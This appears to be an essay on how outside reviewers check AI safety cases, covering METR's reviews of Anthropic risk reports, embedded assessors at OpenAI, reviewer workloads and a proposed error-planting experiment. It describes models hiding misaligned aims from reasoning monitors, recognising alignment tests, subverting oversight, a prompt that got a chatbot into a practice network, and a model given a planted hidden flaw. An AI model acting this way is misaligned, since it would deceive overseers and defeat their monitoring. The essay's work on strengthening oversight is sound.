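Suppose the safety case for Heron, the original chatbot that is poor at hacking, contains three mistakes. One is an error in reasoning. The developer tested only what Heron could do by itself, but concludes that it would not help a novice. A careful reader could catch this from the document alone.

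Another mistake is in the evidence. The developer counted all fifty break-in attempts as failures, even though the practice network crashed during twelve of them. A reviewer would need the test logs to discover this. Without those twelve attempts, the results are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7.6%, instead of almost 6%.

The last mistake is an omission. An engineer once used an unusual prompt to get Heron into a practice network and mentioned it in the company's internal chat, but nobody added it to the safety case. A reviewer would probably have to read the chat or talk to the engineer to find out about it.

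*LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewers may have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument in a safety case that runs to hundreds of pages. Writers also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. An argument graph would make the argument easier to find, but it would not supply the missing logs or the engineer's message.

### Evidence from other industries

The evidence for safety cases is weak, as Buhl and colleagues describe, and it is hard to improve because serious accidents are rare. Measuring how well reviewers find errors should be easier. A researcher can put known errors into a safety case, give it to several people and count how many errors each person finds. Few such experiments seem to have been published, so there is no good figure for the share of errors a typical reviewer catches or for how often two reviewers agree.

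Practitioners' accounts of their own work are a weaker substitute. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports the experiences of 19 practitioners. Twelve had used defeaters to challenge an argument. One thought the best method was a big open discussion between the reviewers and the writers, while others used checklists, often based on standards such as UL 4600. Some also had concerns about review. These answers show which methods experienced people trust, but that trust is poor evidence that a method works, because a reviewer who misses an error may never find out.

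### Language models as reviewers

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that programs that check the structure of a safety case help much less with its content. Language models can look for a broader range of defeaters, but the paper found that these methods had limited coverage and still relied on human judgement. One of them may be CoDefeater, a 2024 method that *Defeater Cards* (2026) also cites. Models have improved a great deal since then, so somebody should repeat the tests before relying on the old results, good or bad.

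A model could be useful even if most of its objections were wrong. Suppose it lists sixty possible defeaters for Heron's safety case and nine are real. A person who needs half an hour to check each one would finish in thirty hours, which is not long to spend finding nine real defects. But the list wouldn't show how many defects the model had missed.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review by Claude of about two pages. Anthropic deserves credit for including it, but the arrangement is partly circular, because the report argues that Claude models are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and a misaligned model might leave the best objections out of its review. A model from another developer would be a better choice. An assessor could run an open-weight one on its own computers, so that no competitor saw the confidential parts.

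### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The best public evidence about outside review of AI safety arguments is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4. METR started on 20 August 2025 with an unredacted draft of the report and published its review on 28 October. It also received sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and a draft of the company's internal critique.

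Some of the faults METR found were in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to prompt injection and jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that this is barely evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable. METR also thought that the model might be able to hide misaligned aims without writing about them in its reasoning. Anthropic's evidence against this came partly from alignment tests, which the model might have recognized as tests.

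METR found a more important fault by asking questions. If a developer penalizes a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to keep its bad intentions out of the text, which makes monitors that read the text less reliable. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A closer reading of the draft could not have revealed this, because Anthropic itself had not known.

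METR was less able to check for omissions. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. If one employee in ten (an invented figure) knew of an important omission, a single interview would miss it 90% of the time, and ten interviews would miss it about 35% of the time. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

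METR's review at one stage listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 and 3, none of them serious enough to change the conclusion that the risk was low. Some of the final twelve were new, so more than eleven of the original issues had gone. Outside review clearly improved the document. How many faults METR missed is unknown, but there is a way to estimate that when two people review the same document separately:

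*total faults ≈ (faults A found × faults B found) / faults both found*

If one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 18, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to find the obvious faults. Anthropic's internal team and METR both reviewed the pilot report, but METR had seen a draft of the internal review, so the overlap between their findings can't be used for this estimate. A database could collect first drafts from two reviewers before they talk to each other.

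METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main worry was again that the model might recognize tests. METR had also noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence, but it isn't available to anyone deciding whether to release a model.

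METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the report and recommended that readers use the first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. This is another reason for a database to keep old versions, since a final version that includes the reviewer's corrections doesn't show what the developer would have published without outside review.

### More access, less to publish

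METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report twice, on very different terms. For one review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions.

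METR had extensive non-public data for its review of the section on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement could affect a decision, because crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger action.

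But readers can't check most of the reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on the same day, explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it a greater loss that other experts can't offer their own.

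METR reviewed the Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and automated research reports, and each time it accepted the developer's main conclusion about catastrophic risk. The conclusions may have been right, or METR may be too lenient, and three cases are too few to tell. Suppose nine safety cases in ten are sound, and a strict reviewer accepts 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. That reviewer would accept three in a row about 67% of the time, while a reviewer who accepts everything would always do so. To find out whether a reviewer is too lenient, somebody has to give it arguments that are known to be bad.

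### Assessors inside OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such late testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

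OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which analyses models' inner workings). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
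| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Models' raw reasoning, past transcripts, safety case documentation | It can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

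Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. Their access to safety case documentation is especially relevant to a database. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and how any refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see them.

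Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting oversight;
- strong tests do not get models to subvert it;
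- models have not tried to do so during use inside the company;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A database could store a verdict on each claim, even if OpenAI withheld some of the evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design centered on verifying or falsifying a developer's claims, which would also make assessments of different companies easier to compare.

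Critics say this is much less than employee-level access, and Transluce agrees that it isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

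The critics' point about employees seems right, at least for omissions. An assessor who read OpenAI's internal chat before the Hugging Face break-in might have realized how serious the May warning signs were. An employee with a similar worry today might hesitate to raise it with an assessor if OpenAI would know about the conversation beforehand.

OpenAI also decides which individuals may take part, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Its protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Conflicts are hard to avoid in such a small field. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on earlier research, and Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Readers of the record should know about both ties, though neither shows that an assessor will be lenient.

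OpenAI's principles for safety assessors, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, include time to fix problems before the findings are published. That delay is reasonable for a security hole, but if the flaw is in the argument for releasing a model, the public might not learn of it until after the release.

### How fast the work arrives

As models become too capable for outside assessors' own tests, the assessors depend more on what the developer tells them. METR assessed three successive versions of Anthropic's Mythos model in five months. For Mythos 5, in June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for METR to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212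 benchmarks. Mythos 5.2 followed ten weeks later. METR had recorded its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November.

There is no known public count of people qualified to do this work, but the demand for them can be roughly estimated. Suppose ten developers each release two major models and three updates a year. METR's pilot review took about fifty working days. If three people worked on it half-time (METR says only that the team was small), the review took about 75 reviewer-days. Apollo's assessment would take about 500 if all six people work full-time. Reviewing an update might take 15.

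| Work in the invented year | Number | Reviewer-days each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a new model's safety case | 20 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Review of an update | 30 | 15 | 450 |
| Assessment inside a company | 10 | 500 | 5,000 |
| All work | | | 6,950 |

If each reviewer spends 200 days a year on reviews, reviewing the documents alone would take about 10 people, and reviewing everything would take about 35. That is a small number, but these people would have to know frontier AI well, and developers want to hire them too. Covering cyber, biological and misalignment risks separately would take more specialists. Illinois's compulsory audits will add to the demand for reviewers from 2028.

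Deadlines are a bigger problem than the total amount of review work each year. If a review takes 75 person-days, an assessor needs seven or eight people working at once to finish it in ten business days. If three developers release models in the same fortnight, the field needs about 23 reviewers. Reviewers who are short of time will probably check the reasoning, which they can do from the document, and skip the logs and interviews.

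Assessors could save time by reviewing companies instead of models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does this for several developers at once, using their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR plans to repeat the review periodically, regardless of what the companies release. A review of a company's monitoring could support several safety cases, but someone would still have to check whether each new model could evade that monitoring.

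METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 under unpaid agreements, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. This removes one incentive to please the developer. But the developer can still decline to invite a harsh assessor back, and unpaid assessors need other funding. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the assessor. At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 a day, the whole year's work would cost $13.9 million, or about $1.4 million for each developer, which companies of this size could easily afford.

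### Planting known errors

Anthropic has already run something close to a proper test of reviewers. It trained a model on fake documents to give it a hidden flaw, then had people and AI systems look for it. The reviewers found the flaw, but this is weak evidence that they would find subtler flaws. In its review of the pilot report, METR was unimpressed because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger.

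The same approach would work for safety cases. An independent team could plant five errors in each of twelve realistic cases. Some errors would be in the reasoning, some would be in the evidence, and some would be omissions of facts that appear in the accompanying logs or staff messages. Each of 24 reviewers would get four of these cases in random order, two with access to a database of past defeaters and two without. Each reviewer would also get a case with no planted errors, to measure how often reviewers object to sound arguments. The reviewers would list the faults they found and decide whether to accept each case.

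That gives 240 chances to find a planted error with the database and 240 without it. Suppose reviewers find 40% of the errors without it and 55% with it. The margin of error on the difference would be about 9 percentage points, or perhaps 12 after allowing for differences in reviewers' skill, so the experiment could detect a benefit of this size but not a small one. Because several people would review each case, the results would also show how often reviewers agree on whether to accept it. Language models could review the same cases at little extra cost.

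Half of the errors should resemble defeaters in the database, and half should be unlike anything in it. Otherwise the experiment could hide the danger that worries critics of a common form, which is that reviewers would miss more of the errors nobody had thought of before. If the database raised the discovery rate for familiar errors from 40% to 70% but lowered it for new ones from 40% to 25%, the average would still rise by 7.5 points.

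At three days per case, the experiment would take 360 reviewer-days, about 5% of the work in the hypothetical year. Its main weakness is that reviewers who know they are in an experiment may search harder than usual. Developers could later agree to let an independent body occasionally insert a false claim into a real safety case, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans. The body would have to reveal the false claim before anyone used the review to make a decision.
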